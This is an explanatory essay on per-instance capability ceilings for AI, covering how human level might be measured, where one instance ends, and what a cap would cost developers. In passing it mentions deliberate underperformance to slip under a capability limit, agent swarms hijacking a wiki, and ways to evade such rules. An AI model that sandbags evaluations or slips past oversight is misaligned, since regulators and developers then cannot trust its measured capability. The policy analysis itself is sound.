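# Would AI developers cap each AI instance at human level when rivals do not?

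## What a ceiling on each AI instance is, and why anyone would want one

A per-instance ceiling is a rule that no single running copy of an AI model may exceed a stated level of capability, however many copies run at once. For example, a company might have customers who want it to rewrite old software and screen drug candidates in quantities no human workforce could handle. It could train one model far more capable than any human expert, or run ten thousand copies of a model no better than a good expert and organise them roughly as a large firm organises its staff. A ceiling at expert level would allow only the second approach. People who favour such a rule hope that many expert-level copies could provide most of what very powerful AI could offer, without anyone building a model far above human level. No frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability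 available, has adopted such a ceiling.

### Models, instances and collectives

A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own context, the text it has received and produced so far. Developers usually run an instance inside software called a scaffold or harness, which supplies tools, memory and a way to work in steps. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model reads its context and calls a program, the program's output is added to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. The scaffold changes what the instance can do. One pass through a model is a bounded computation, but the same model with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation a computer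 can. A ceiling that measured only the bare model would miss much of the capability available to customers.

Instances that divide work among themselves form a collective system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent directs the job. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The customer sees one product, but a per-instance ceiling applies to each agent separately and doesn't limit what the four can produce together.

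*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence by the results of a whole system rather than each instance, and the system may consist of millions of instances. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem. By that definition, a developer could build a superintelligence while keeping every instance at or below human level.

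### Which kinds of superintelligence it rules out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the discussion site EA Forum has a short entry on each. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent. EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* describes many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Companies and academic fields are already collective intelligences, so ten thousand copies of an AI working like a big company might not meet that standard, though a billion well-organised copies might.

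A per-instance ceiling rules out quality superintelligence, which Bostrom explains using the gap between humans and other animals. But it permits collective superintelligence, as its supporters want.

Whether the ceiling covers speed is unsettled. An instance that writes in four minutes what an expert would write in a month has produced nothing the expert could not, so it breaks the ceiling only if the rule limits speed. The choice matters commercially because extra copies cannot always substitute for speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would finish ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a bit sooner than one. Limiting speed could also improve safety. People need to monitor agents and override them in time, and *Regulating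 AI Agents* (2026) points out how difficult that becomes when the agents operate at superhuman speed and scale.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they do well directly, but that each could eventually produce the others. A large collective of expert-level researchers can research AI, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that systems no better than humans at that work would still speed it up, because there would be more of them and they would run faster. A ceiling therefore has to limit what the collective builds as well as the instances in it.

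### The safety case and the main doubt

The case for a ceiling is that people can judge the work of an expert-level agent more easily than the work of something far beyond them. Another expert can read the code, ask why the agent chose one approach over another, and recognise a bad reason. This matters because oversight of AI still depends ultimately on human judgement, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes, and mistakes of judgement during training become part of the system. As outputs grow longer and more complex, human judgement is becoming the least reliable part of oversight. *LLM Wardens* (2026) finds the problem most pronounced where the AI outperforms its evaluator. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on political theory to reach a stronger conclusion. Societies already delegate power to bodies with more expertise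 than the public has, such as central banks, and rely on several separate checks to control them. Rost argues that under a radical gap in ability those checks begin to fail together, since each depends on the same human capacity to oversee. Rost is writing about a superintelligence that holds public authority, so the argument applies to a commercial coding agent only by analogy, though the mechanism does not seem to depend on that authority. The safety case also assumes that checking becomes much harder not far above expert level. If people with good tools could reliably judge models well beyond themselves, a ceiling at expert level would give up capability for little gain.

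The main doubt about capping each instance is that a collective can be dangerous even if no member is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility of simple AI systems inadvertently forming a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that no member has, and cites work on groups of agents that could combine harmless individual abilities to carry out a cyberattack. The members need not intend any harm. In an example from *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents that would never spread misinformation on their own still set off a cascade that amplifies a false belief. Franco and Gershenson prove the general point that agents safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. *Worse Together* (2026) lists real incidents, including one involving the AI platform Hugging Face and another in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global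 AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore asks companies that deploy agents to test how they behave together, even when each has passed its own safety evaluation.

This evidence counts against a ceiling less clearly than it seems to. Franco and Gershenson's results concern what no method can guarantee in every case, and they apply to single agents as well. The agent in their central proof simply runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a second, dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is unsafe therefore means predicting whether an arbitrary program will halt, which no algorithm can do. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle but is still intractable in general. These results don't depend on how intelligent the model is, so they count against certifying one superhuman agent as much as against certifying a crowd of modest ones. The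 agents in the incidents had no ceiling, so the incidents show that groups can go wrong, but not whether a capped group is worse than a single uncapped model.

A narrower worry remains, which is that a ceiling gives developers a reason to build larger collectives. Tomašev and colleagues note that most existing safety methods assume one powerful system, and they warn that general intelligence which arises across a network of lesser agents might go unrecognised at first. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much near-identical copies of one model gain from working together, beyond the benefit of doing many things at once. If they gain little, the ten thousand copies are less frightening than they might seem, but also a poorer substitute for the one strong model.

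### What a ceiling is not

A pause stops frontier development for a time, whatever level each developer has reached, while a ceiling lets developers below the limit keep training and those at the limit make their models cheaper to run. But a ceiling may be stricter than a pause in another way, because some AI systems already produce work beyond the ordinary expert. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A pause would leave those systems in service. An expert-level ceiling would require their developers to withdraw them if a single instance can do such work, but not if it takes a large team of instances, each within the limit.

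Pacing means deliberately slowing the rise in frontier AI capability. It sets no limit on how high capability can eventually go, so a developer could honour a pacing agreement for years and still end up with the kind of model a ceiling forbids.

Access limits restrict who may use a model. A ceiling applies inside the company as well as outside it, so a company that kept a superhuman model for its own researchers and sold customers only a weaker one would break the ceiling while satisfying a strict access rule.

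A ceiling on each instance does not limit how many instances there are, and the number could become very large. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the past decade's trends in hardware, investment and efficiency held for another ten years, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. For every instance that can run today, that would in principle be enough to run ten billion, more than the number of people alive. A government worried about the number of instances, for example because of unemployment, would need a separate rule.

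### The closest published proposals

The idea that superintelligent services don't require a superintelligent agent goes back at least to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes many task-focused AI services that together do nearly everything people want done. Drexler did not propose holding each service at human level. He thought a language translation service, for example, could be both safe and superintelligent at translating.

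Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes closer to a ceiling. He proposes a hard legal cap on the computation that goes into a neural network. He would also limit how fast a whole system of connected networks may run, so his scheme restrains the collective to some extent too. Within those limits, he would allow composite systems in which no component comes close to human-level general intelligence and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. Aguirre concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability.

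The other closely related proposal is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends rather than predicts. As Scott Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China raise a shared capability limit together, then hold it from the mid-2030s at around the level of top human geniuses, while millions to billions of copies work on making more advanced AI safe. The safeguards are mainly keeping the AIs inside guarded data centres and monitoring them. Alexander says that, with enough care, these could contain models at that level, but not a superintelligence.

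In the terms used here, the plan is pacing followed by a ceiling that lifts once people trust the alignment of what comes next, though Semafor understandably reported it as a temporary pause. The ceiling is well above the good expert of the opening example. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, call this level "top-expert-dominating AI".

Without a rule, AI may not stay near expert level for long. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives even odds that less than four years will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a one-in-four chance that it will take less than one year. These are one writer's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a developer that stopped at the ceiling would soon be able to build a stronger model, as would its rivals, and customers would be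 ready to pay for it.

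## Choosing what to limit and where to set the line

A law that told developers to keep every AI instance at human level would be unclear, because the phrase has no settled meaning. Aguirre argues that people differ too much at any kind of mental work for there to be a single human level, and that an AI system's skills are so uneven that it will be far ahead of people in some and behind in others. Anyone designing a limit must therefore specify which people to compare the AI with and whether one superhuman skill breaks the rule. They must also choose a quantity to measure and decide how much of the surrounding software belongs to one instance.

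### Whose level counts

Depending on which people define human level, AI models could reach the cap years earlier or later. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses mainly technical and scientific benchmarks to place groups of people on the same capability index as AI models. The index is a single score computed from many benchmarks. The lab entered each group's published test results as though the group were another model, then estimated when the best AI models passed it.

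| Group | Index score | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (such as crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (highly educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (such as a PhD-level specialist) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet passed |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

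GPT-5, the strongest model in the lab's data, scored 2.81. On these figures, a ceiling at the level of the average human would exclude the best models released since late 2022, and a ceiling at the level of the domain expert would exclude the best since spring 2025. A ceiling at the level of the top performer would allow about two years and five months of progress beyond the domain expert.

The positions are rough because most groups' positions come from only two to four scores. The top performer's comes from two, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from a top player on a benchmark called GeoBench. That would be a weak basis for a legal limit. The lab also warns that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity and the long, iterative work of real jobs, so a model can match a specialist's score without being able to replace the specialist.

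The safety case for a cap favours setting it at the level of a good professional rather than that of the best human experts. People can check an instance's work only if there are plenty of reviewers as able as the instance. Most fields have many good professionals but only a handful of people at the very top, too few to read the output of a million copies. Developers would presumably prefer the higher limit, since it would let them sell more capable instances.

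Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, sets its line higher still, at top-expert-dominating AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working test is whether such a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, which no person could do. Aguirre, who calls roughly the same level full AGI (artificial general intelligence), compares it to the combined intelligence of a large collection of top experts. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the level as like humans, but cheaper and faster, which understates it, because an instance at Plan A's limit would already be more capable than any individual expert.

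The definition also sets a minimum level of ability, while a cap needs a maximum. An AI counts as top-expert-dominating once its weakest skills match those of the best people, and by then its strongest skills may be far beyond theirs. The project's next milestone, superintelligence, comes when AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Anyone writing Plan A's limit into law would have to specify how far an AI may go beyond the first milestone toward the second.

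### One superhuman skill or many

The strictest rule would forbid an instance from outperforming people at anything. It would ban today's general models and much existing software, because computers have long been better than people at arithmetic and chess.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up to the lab's comparison, replaces the single score with four because one scale could not rank both people and models correctly. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. By late August 2026, the best models had probably passed average people on the abstract puzzles but still trailed experts. On long tasks that models must work through step by step, they had roughly reached the level of the skilled generalist. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the probability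 that they had passed each human group was 85% to 95%, depending on the group.

These estimates have weaknesses. The data cover only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently, mostly on the long tasks. The science result also depends heavily on breadth of recall, which is only part of doing science. But AI has a clear lead on the tests themselves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 95% and specialists scored 81%.

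Success in mathematics is harder to dismiss as recall. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-grade problems that often take experts hours of joint work, is one of the tests behind the science score, and on that score the models stood above even committees of experts. The Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues mention is even harder to dismiss, because there was no known answer to recall. A rule of "nowhere above human" would therefore require withdrawing existing models. On the science measure, that would include every model since 2023, because they all score above the human groups.

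The alternative is to let an instance be superhuman at some things and limit the combination. Aguirre's version uses three properties:

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A self-driving car qualifies.
- **Generality** is strong if a system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies.
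- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies.

Aguirre considers systems that combine all three the most dangerous. Under the proposal, a system strong in only one would face no requirements before training. Developers would have to register a system strong in two with a national authority. For a system strong in all three, they would also need the authority to approve a safety and security plan before training began. They would be liable for any harm that system caused, even if they were not at fault, unless they could show that it was safe and controllable.

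This approach allows AlphaFold, however superhuman it becomes, and also a brilliant general model that only answers questions. But autonomy is easy to add. A developer could sell a passive model and leave customers to write the short program that turns it into an agent. Aguirre's wording, "can easily be made to perform", is meant to cover this case, but it also covers most capable general models. Aguirre wrote in March 2025, and models that now handle long tasks about as well as a skilled generalist probably meet all three definitions, so even this more permissive rule would apply to products already on sale.

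### Training compute and running speed

Computation is the easiest thing to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 operations, more than any system had used when he wrote. His limit covers all the computation behind an output, including preparing the data, training the model and running it.

The figure has no direct connection to human level. OpenAI's o3 was within it, yet Aguirre thought o3 might already be at expert level in mathematics and programming when given suitable tools. AlphaFold is superhuman at its one task, though its training used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that a large training run should be enough to put a system in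 a stricter class, but that a small one would not prove it belonged in a looser class.

Aguirre's accounting closes one loophole by counting a large model's training towards the total of any small model that learns from its outputs. But the count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input, and it excludes trial models that staff reject. A developer could hire people to edit the material passing from one stage to the next and claim that the count restarts each time. Whether this worked would depend largely on how strictly a regulator read "significant".

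The companion limit caps running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Aguirre estimates that o3 probably used between 10^21 and 10^22 operations on each puzzle in a well-known abstract reasoning test. A competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, so o3 would have needed about 10^20 operations per second to keep pace. The cap would therefore limit o3 to roughly human speed on that kind of problem.

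A cap of 10^20 operations per second limits how fast a system computes, but doesn't hold its answers to human quality. Suppose a puzzle takes 10^22 operations. A system that solves it in 50 seconds runs at twice the permitted rate, while one that takes ten minutes runs at a sixth of that rate and gives the same answer. A developer could therefore comply by slowing the product down, and a more efficient model could think much faster than a person without reaching the cap. The limit of 10^27 total operations would eventually restrain even a system that stays within the rate cap. A model that used half of that total in training and then worked on one problem at the full permitted rate would use up the other half in about 58 days.

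### A capability index

A limit on capability itself is closer to what people who want a ceiling care about, but someone has to turn capability into a number. The best-known method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it underlies the index published by the research group Epoch AI. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which determines how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

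score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1, the formula gives GPT-4 about 40% and GPT-5 about 66%. With a slope of 3, the scores are 23% and 88%.

A computer searches for the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original work used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks. Only the differences between values are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

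A single capability score describes AI models better than it describes people. Even for models, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture capability, and they found some models better than predicted at coding and others better with images. The problem is worse for people. When General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included every benchmark, average humans scored above domain experts, because researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions, which are hard for models, and experts on difficult science. The Policy Lab got a sensible order only by removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. The index had no human baseline of its own when it appeared, according to a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so a line at "human level" would depend on outside estimates and on choices such as which benchmarks to include.

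A developer could keep a highly capable model under an index limit in several ways. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field, so a company could stay under the limit with a model that was superhuman at chemistry but mediocre elsewhere. It could also deliberately make a model underperform. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers this detectable, though the reliability of tests for it is a separate problem.

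Even an honest developer would be somewhat unsure whether its model was under the limit. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can slightly shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed. A model just under the limit could therefore become illegal unless the law fixed one version of the index. Scores are also least certain for the strongest models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's use of the method, most benchmarks were too easy to place Claude Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic's internal version relies mostly on private tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

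The AI Futures Project suggests the index as one way to restrict which models may help with AI research, but prefers a simpler rule based on age. For this work, companies could use only models that finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. That would slow progress, but the permitted level would keep rising as newer models became old enough to use, so an age rule cannot serve as a fixed ceiling.

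### Time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It sounds more concrete than an index score, but the two are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which the horizon equals e^(3.69C − 4.58), apparently in minutes, which gives about three hours for GPT-5. Because the relationship is exponential, an error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by about 45%.

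Although a time horizon is measured in human working time, no number of hours corresponds to human level. The AI Futures Project explains that the natural reading of a three-hour horizon in coding is that you are better off using the AI for tasks that take people much less than three hours and hiring a person for much longer ones. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Any finite limit therefore keeps the AI below people on long tasks while allowing it to be far better on short ones. That might be acceptable, or even attractive, in a per-instance ceiling, because it would leave long projects to people or to teams of instances. But a developer could cut a month's project into three-hour pieces, pass detailed notes from each instance to the next, and sell what is in effect one worker with a month-long horizon.

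### Combining several measures

Since each measure misses something, a designer might use several, and the method of combining them would then matter as much as the numbers. Toh and Jain rate systems on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field they work in, and their purpose and safety record, then put each system in the highest class that any one of these indicates. Their classes mainly determine who may have access, but the same method could be used to set a ceiling. It would put a superhuman question-answering system in the top class for capability alone, whereas Aguirre would treat such a system more leniently because it lacked autonomy.

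The Toh and Jain method is harder to evade because a low score on one measure cannot offset a high score on another. But it also brings back the rollback problem if the measures are narrow enough. The OECD, for example, describes AI capabilities on nine scales. If a ceiling required a system to stay at or below expert level on all nine, a model could fail because of one skill that nobody considered dangerous.

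### Where an instance ends

All these limits assume that a regulator can tell what one instance is. The same weights can do much more with longer reasoning, better tools or several tries. Aguirre notes that on GPQA Diamond the conventional model GPT-4o scored 56% and o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 88%, while human experts averaged 70%. Some of that gain came from extra training, but more computation at run time can by itself move a model across the line.

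Suppose the ceiling is 70% on a set of hard programming problems, because a good professional solves that share. A model solves any given problem 30% of the time on the first attempt, and automatic tests show whether an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^n. Two attempts give 51%, three give 66%, four give 76% and ten give 97%. The same model, with unchanged weights, is therefore under the ceiling with three attempts and over it with four. Real gains are usually smaller, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems and many jobs have no automatic test.

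Now suppose that four instances make one attempt each and a simple program keeps whichever solution passes. Each instance scores 30%, well under the ceiling, but the group scores 76%. The computation and the result are the same as when one instance tried four times. Whether this breaks the rule depends only on how the rule counts instances.

A narrow definition would treat each context as a separate instance. Developers could then avoid the limit by starting a new context whenever the old one approached it and carrying the notes across. A wide definition would count everything that contributed to an output, as Aguirre's accounting does. That would prevent the workaround, but it would also treat a team of a thousand modest instances as one very capable system, and allowing such teams was the reason for limiting instances separately.

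A workable rule probably has to set a budget for each instance that limits how long it may reason, which tools it may use, how much memory it may carry over and whether it may start sub-agents. The regulator would then measure the model at the top of that budget. Among current indexes, Epoch AI's gives each model one value, based on its best score on each benchmark, while the four-axis version scores each effort setting separately. If a ceiling followed the four-axis practice, a developer could legally sell a very strong model at a low setting. The limit would then depend on a setting that the developer could change in moments.

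Shared memory and direct communication blur the boundary further. Aguirre points out that neural networks can merge what they have learned, and that AI systems could communicate in ways more efficient than human language but harder to understand. Two instances that constantly exchange their internal numbers are barely separate. A designer could require instances to communicate only in language that people can read. This would sacrifice some efficiency, but a human expert could still follow what each instance contributed.

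## Estimating what the ceiling costs a developer

A developer that accepts a ceiling gives up the strongest model it could build. AI safety researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an AI system the safer way. The tax can range from zero, where the safer system works as well and costs as little as the riskier one and nobody has a reason to build the riskier one, to total, where the safer system is useless and the developer must choose between a risky system and none. The tax on a ceiling lies between these extremes and depends mostly on how well capped instances can do the work of one stronger model.

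The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to such a tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them agree to it together. The other is to reduce it, by making safer methods cheaper or better. For a ceiling, the first response means laws and agreements, and the second means finding better ways to organise capped instances and check their work.

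### Performance, cost and date

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes three ways a safer system can fall behind its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs about as little to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon.

A ceiling does not delay a developer's releases at first. Expert-level instances generally arrive before superhuman ones, so a capped developer can sell them without waiting for a new discovery. Once a rival's model exceeds human level, however, the capped developer cannot release a comparable one while it keeps the ceiling. Whether it can still match the rival's performance depends on whether any number of its instances can replace that model. If some number can, the cost depends on how many it takes.

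Kokotajlo sketches three futures, as illustrations rather than forecasts, in which different kinds of competitiveness decide who wins. In the first, AI that reaches a certain level improves so quickly that the first project to get there gains control. A project that was twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it finished 100 days later. A capped developer could not win if the decisive level were above the ceiling. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, and cost and performance both matter. Capped instances could compete if they were cheap enough. In the third, powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get. Low prices would help a capped developer little, because even a thousand competent advisers may not match one brilliant strategist.

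### How many instances replace one stronger model

The simplest way to replace a stronger model is to have many capped instances attempt the same job and keep a result that works, as in the earlier programming example. Assume again that the attempts are independent and that someone can tell which ones succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability q of at least one success is

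N = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds on 2% needs 114. If the success rate is zero because the job requires an idea the model never has, no number of attempts is enough.

The developer doesn't always have to pay for all those attempts. If the instances work one after another and stop at the first success, they need an average of between four and five attempts in the first case and 45 in the second. This saves the customer money but takes longer.

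Current prices give a sense of when this pays. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. The company's Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much, at $4 and $20 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5*). Suppose a stronger model costs twice as much per attempt as a weaker one and succeeds on 90% of jobs at the first attempt. To match that success rate for the same money, the weaker model must succeed on about 45% of its attempts if it makes them one at a time, or about 68% if the customer wants them all made at once. List prices include profit, so the developer's own break-even point could differ.

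Another limit is that extra instances can't speed up steps that each depend on the one before. If those steps take up a fifth of the time one instance needs for a job, even a huge team can finish it at most five times faster. Ten instances would finish it 3.6 times faster, and a hundred would finish it 4.8 times faster. Running a single instance faster shortens the sequential part as well, so a ceiling that also limited speed would put the developer at a greater disadvantage. A team can sometimes reduce the sequential share by reorganising the job, or by starting work on several possible next steps before it knows which one it will need. But coordination increases that share, because instances that wait for one another's messages add sequential steps.

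### Where the arithmetic fails

Programming with good automatic tests comes closest to meeting the assumptions. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to one with 32 billion. With eight attempts and tests to check them, the small model matched a single attempt by the large one on one benchmark and beat it on three others, while using less than a quarter of the memory and running 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. On those tasks, a developer would have lost nothing by using the smaller model. But when the model had to write its own tests, many of those tests on one benchmark failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, and on another benchmark even a large number of attempts often included no correct program.

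Attempts by one model are also far from independent. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model averaged a 24% success rate per attempt on 441 hard problems. Eight attempts included a correct answer 60% of the time, and sixteen did so 69% of the time. Independent attempts with a 24% success rate would have reached 89% and 99%. The average can include some problems that the model solves nearly every time and others that it almost never solves, and extra attempts help little with either kind.

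Even those figures overstate what a customer would receive, since the system had to choose one answer. Its choice was correct about 38% of the time, whether it chose from eight attempts or sixteen. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that more attempts can increase the chance that a good answer appears among them (coverage) without providing more of the information needed to recognise it (identifiability).

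A small error rate in checking can ruin the method. For example, a checker might pass every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones. If the model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, an answer that passes is correct 83% of the time. If it succeeds on only 2%, an answer that passes is correct 29% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't improve that figure. A faulty checker therefore does the most damage when the capped model is much less capable than the model it is meant to replace. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such false passes limited the accuracy of repeated attempts and the best number of attempts was often small.

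Better checking is one way to reduce the tax. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines the scores of several unreliable checkers into a better one. Training a much smaller checker to imitate the combination kept 98.2% of the gain in accuracy and cut the computation by 99.97%. Checking 114 attempts can therefore take little computation, if the original checkers' scores contained useful information.

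### What happens when agents divide the work

Repeated attempts make little use of organisation. A company would more likely divide a job among its instances, and whether this works depends on the job. In the main experiment, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams had agents that discussed the job, and hybrid teams had both. Every system had the same instructions and tools, and the researchers matched the total number of working rounds so that teams could not win just by doing more work.

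The team results below are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computing | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
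| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, as in the financial report described earlier, because agents can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order. A team split these steps between an agent that looked up the recipe, one that checked the inventory and one that made the wall. Only the last agent was necessary, and messages among the three used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

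Kim and colleagues estimate that teams also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, with hybrid teams using the most. Teams tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. Expert-level instances would presumably exceed 45% on much ordinary work. A capped developer would therefore use one instance for most jobs and keep teams for jobs that one instance usually fails. The results suggest that those teams would help if the job could be divided.

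On the finance tasks, Google's models averaged 28% alone and OpenAI's averaged 46.5%. With a coordinator, Google's models reached 74%, so teams of weaker models far outperformed stronger models working alone. But OpenAI's models reached 79% with a coordinator, which means that a rival with no ceiling could organise its stronger models in the same way and stay ahead.

The experiment can't show what a collective of thousands would do, because its teams had at most four agents. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, and the statistical model behind the 45% threshold explained about 37% of the variation in results. All the AI models date from 2025 or earlier.

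Later work supports the view that dividing a task among agents adds little by itself. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required several linked facts. At every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and the best team design 38%.

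Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If C is everything an agent knows about a problem, and M is a message it writes from C, then M cannot contain more information about the correct answer than C does. A team that passes messages can lose information at each handover, while a single agent keeps it all. The argument assumes that the agent uses everything in its context well. Real models can overlook facts in a long or cluttered context, and a team may then do better because each member has less to read. A ceiling that limits how much memory an instance may carry would therefore make teams more useful, or at least harder to avoid.

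Larger teams of instances need more coordination, as software managers know from human staff. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. In larger groups, both the tokens per agent and the total rose. The study measured efficiency rather than the quality of the finished applications, but its results give no reason to expect that ten thousand instances could work efficiently on one program.

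Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, and even more than a thousand. If so, eight is not a general limit. But Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its strongest lead agent, and a ceiling would apply to the lead agent too. The lead agent has to divide the job, notice when two results conflict and decide what to do next, and a capped one might do this badly when the job is very large.

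### What customers pay for strength

Most customers don't use the strongest model available. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business use through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models. Customers used models near the frontier for programming but much weaker ones for translation and role-play. When the researchers ranked all usage by model capability, even the 90th percentile was well below the best model. In that market, a ceiling slightly below the frontier would have left most sales unaffected.

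But customers upgrade to better models, so the average price paid per token stayed roughly the same even though the price of the capability that was state of the art in 2023 fell about a thousandfold. The median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a later version of the study quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. A ceiling fixed at today's frontier could therefore soon be in the middle of the market.

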